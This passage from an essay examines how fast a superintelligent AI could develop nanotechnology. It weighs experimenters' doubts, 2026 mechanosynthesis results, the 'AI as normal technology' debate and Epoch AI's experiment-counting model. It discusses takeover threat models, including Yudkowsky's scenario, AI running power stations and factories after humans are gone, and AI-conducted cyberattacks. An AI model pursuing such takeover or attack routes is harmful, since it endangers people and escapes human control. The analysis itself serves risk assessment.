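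The 60-year figure is only a guess about the pace of human research. Moriarty's comment that "we are a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario is also mainly about what laboratories could do in 2023. He has done experiments on this chemistry, but nobody has worked with a superhuman researcher. titotal mostly set that possibility aside, assuming no intelligence explosion in the next decade or so.

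### Could a better researcher skip most of the experiments?

A commenter on titotal's post objected that the important question was whether a million superintelligences could develop nanotechnology within a few years. The commenter put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, but the chance of one made of diamond-like material at only 5%. titotal doubted that the superintelligences could do it in a year with the Earth's resources, and both admitted they were guessing.

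The best evidence for the commenter's side is the success of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the folded shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could do this without planet-sized computers. AlphaFold 2 did it by learning patterns that link a protein's sequence to its shape, without simulating every atom. An AI might find similar shortcuts for mechanosynthesis, so the amount of computation needed for exact simulation doesn't prove that the problem can't be solved.

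But AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures, which experimenters had spent decades measuring. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable dataset, since CBN has published only several hundred attempts at a handful of reactions, all on silicon. An AI could train on quantum calculations instead, but it would learn their errors too, and would need experiments to find out which results to trust. AlphaFold shows that AI can get much more out of good data, but mechanosynthesis has too little of it, which is a reason to expect a period of laboratory work first.

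A much better researcher might also need far fewer experiments. Yudkowsky points out that each bit of information can eliminate at most half of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. A perfect researcher who starts with a million equally likely explanations could therefore find the right one with 20 yes-or-no experiments, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. An experiment that returns a detailed image can rule out even more at once. People surely fall well short of this limit, so there is much room for improvement.

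The limit assumes that the right explanation is among those the researcher is considering and each result is reliable. A contaminated sample violates both assumptions. Some questions also need many trials, however clever the researcher is. To build Drexler's million-atom arm without correcting mistakes, a process could fail on no more than about one step in 700,000. To show by direct testing that the failure rate is that low, with 95% confidence, would take about 2.1 million successes in a row. One instrument running a hundred tests a day would need 57 years, while a thousand of them would need three weeks. Good error correction would make such a demanding test unnecessary.

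Yudkowsky accepts that nobody could afford a million failed attempts at nanotechnology to train an AI, so the AI would have to apply abilities it had learned elsewhere. He also cites AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go has simple, exact rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly and AlphaZero could practise without a real board. Chemists can't yet replace laboratory work with simulation in this way.

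### What the 2026 experiments change

In 2023 titotal described research on diamond mechanosynthesis as "fairly dead" and wrote that placing even one carbon pair had proved too hard. By 2026 CBN was placing carbon pairs on prepared silicon with 93% success. This makes the first steps look easier than they did in 2023 and weakens any forecast based on how little had happened by then. The result doesn't contradict titotal's main argument. In the same post, titotal allowed that a new technique might revive the field and suggested that calculations on silicon might have been more useful to experimenters than those on diamond.

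The results also support titotal's point about simulation. The two bonds that CBN's calculations ranked in the wrong order differed by only about 0.03 electronvolts. Chemists usually call a calculation accurate if its error is below about 0.04 electronvolts, so even an accurate calculation could have ranked them wrongly.

Still, a better researcher might have noticed that the two bonds were nearly equal in strength, which made the outcome uncertain, and gone straight to a design in which one was clearly stronger, as CBN later did for removing silicon. Exploratory engineers use wide margins for the same purpose. If most steps allow such margins, an AI can work with rough calculations and do fewer experiments, but CBN's few reactions don't show whether most do.

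These experiments support Yudkowsky's route less than they support Drexler's general idea. CBN worked in extreme cold and a vacuum, and nobody has shown that proteins mixed in a beaker could build anything similar. titotal asks how a protein machine would keep two reactive tools from sticking together, and why a wobbly biological arm would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. Jones's doubt about getting from soft machinery to hard machinery applies directly to Yudkowsky's scenario, though the scenario could still happen with some other material.

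### Testing and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more generally that the outside world limits the speed of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal but took decades to do it. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates inventing a method from building products that use it and from people adopting those products. For example, a language model is a method, and a code editor that uses one is a product.

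Driverless cars show how the pace of adoption can also limit the pace of invention. A company has to test its cars on a few streets, learn from failures and show that the cars are safe before it can expand. Driving in new places reveals new problems, which the next version has to solve. Faster thinking shortens only part of this cycle. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would remain true even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power are external.

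*Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their argument, adds that the tasks that are easiest to benchmark tend to be the least like professional work, so benchmark scores exaggerate AI's practical effect. METR and Epoch AI found a similar gap when they tried recent models on research and office work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker against a far more capable AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, notes that they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent and leave it out of their account of how people and AI would divide work. AI companies can also adopt AI without waiting for hospitals or schools to change. In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because its companies already automate whatever they can.

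In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee applied these views to the question of when AI could keep itself running and growing if every human died. It would have to operate the power stations, mines and chip factories by itself. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

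Lee's main evidence is that small delivery robots, which already seemed reliable and useful when he saw them six years earlier, are still not common. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. This is plausible because nobody built a TEA laser from written instructions alone.

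Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the skills of chip workers because doing so would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and then improve by trial and error. Another post in Planned Obsolescence predicts that the AI that emerges from automated research will learn new skills from a tiny fraction of the data that today's systems need. Cotra's answer is a reasonable one to the claim that tacit knowledge blocks AI completely, but trial and error in a chip factory takes time in the factory, and she doesn't establish how long the learning would take.

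### Two hundred experiments

Epoch AI's proposal of July 2026 would make such disagreements easier to settle. Epoch AI published it as the personal view of two authors, JS Denain and Anson Ho, who think people have paid far more attention to how good AI will become than to how hard particular technologies are to develop. They recommend three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
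2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies there are, how fast they work and what equipment they can control.
3. Estimate how long that AI would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would use.

They know of only one public example that makes explicit assumptions about AI. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

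Denain and Ho argue that it is enough to model a weaker AI, in answer to the common objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, smarter ones still might, but the attempt to model them would at least show which ability makes the difference.

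An invented example shows how the third step might work. Suppose a project needs 200 successive experiments, each of which takes two weeks, and people also spend two weeks thinking after each one. The total time is:

time = time to build the laboratory + rounds × (time per experiment + thinking time)

A round is one or more experiments done at the same time. Except where noted, the laboratory already exists.

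| Assumptions | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| People do the thinking | 200 | 800 weeks |
| AI thinks instantly | 200 | 400 weeks |
| AI thinks instantly and can run half of the experiments ten at a time | 110 | 220 weeks |
| AI thinks instantly and can run all of them ten at a time | 20 | 40 weeks |
| AI thinks instantly and needs a tenth as many experiments, one at a time | 20 | 40 weeks |
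| As in the previous row, but robots finish each experiment in two days | 20 | 6 weeks |
| As in the previous row, but building the robotic laboratory takes two years | 20 | 110 weeks |

Instant thinking only halves the time, to nearly eight years. Getting it under a year requires either far fewer experiments or running many at once, which helps only if they don't depend on each other's results. An AI could test a thousand tool molecules in parallel, for example, but it couldn't test the second layer of a structure before it knew how to make the first.

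Failed experiments also add time. If half fail for uninteresting reasons, such as a damaged tip, each usable result takes two attempts on average. An AI that thought instantly would then still need 800 weeks, as long as the people would have taken if nothing had gone wrong.

Experimenters are best placed to estimate the turnaround time, meaning how long it takes to get one result they trust, including failed attempts, because they have had plenty of practice with quick feedback. Moriarty's group could say that ten months had not been enough to get clear images of diamond, whereas heating a silicon sample routinely gave a good surface. Experimenters can also say which past experiments had to wait for earlier results. They have much less basis for saying how many rounds of experiments a far better researcher would need, or whether an assembler would take 200 or 20,000.

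### What experimenters' doubts can't settle

The doubts of experimenters such as Moriarty make it look unlikely that nanotechnology would follow within a year or two of very capable AI, unless laboratories are ready beforehand and most of the experiments are unnecessary or can run in parallel. Nobody has shown that these conditions would hold. But the doubts don't justify confidence in a delay of many decades, because the number of experiments needed is unknown and could fall sharply.

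Experimenters' doubts about nanotechnology are almost no help in judging whether AI could rapidly improve its own software. That depends on chips and training runs, and experience with microscope tips doesn't help predict either. The doubts also don't show that nanotechnology is impossible. titotal was more than 95% confident that some self-replicating technology more impressive than bacteria and viruses is possible, but gave a diamond-like nanofactory no more than a 10% chance.

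A long delay would not make AI safe in the meantime, either. Some people who doubt Yudkowsky's scenario think it hardly matters, because weaker AI would take over most human work and transform the world before any AI could build nanotechnology. Yudkowsky also uses nanotechnology only as an example of what a very capable AI might do. If the example fails, his conclusion loses some support, but an AI might use other means.

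Some of those means would need no new technology. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They add that a biological attack still depends on materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, so experimenters' knowledge still matters there. It matters much less for a cyberattack, which an AI can test and carry out entirely on computers.
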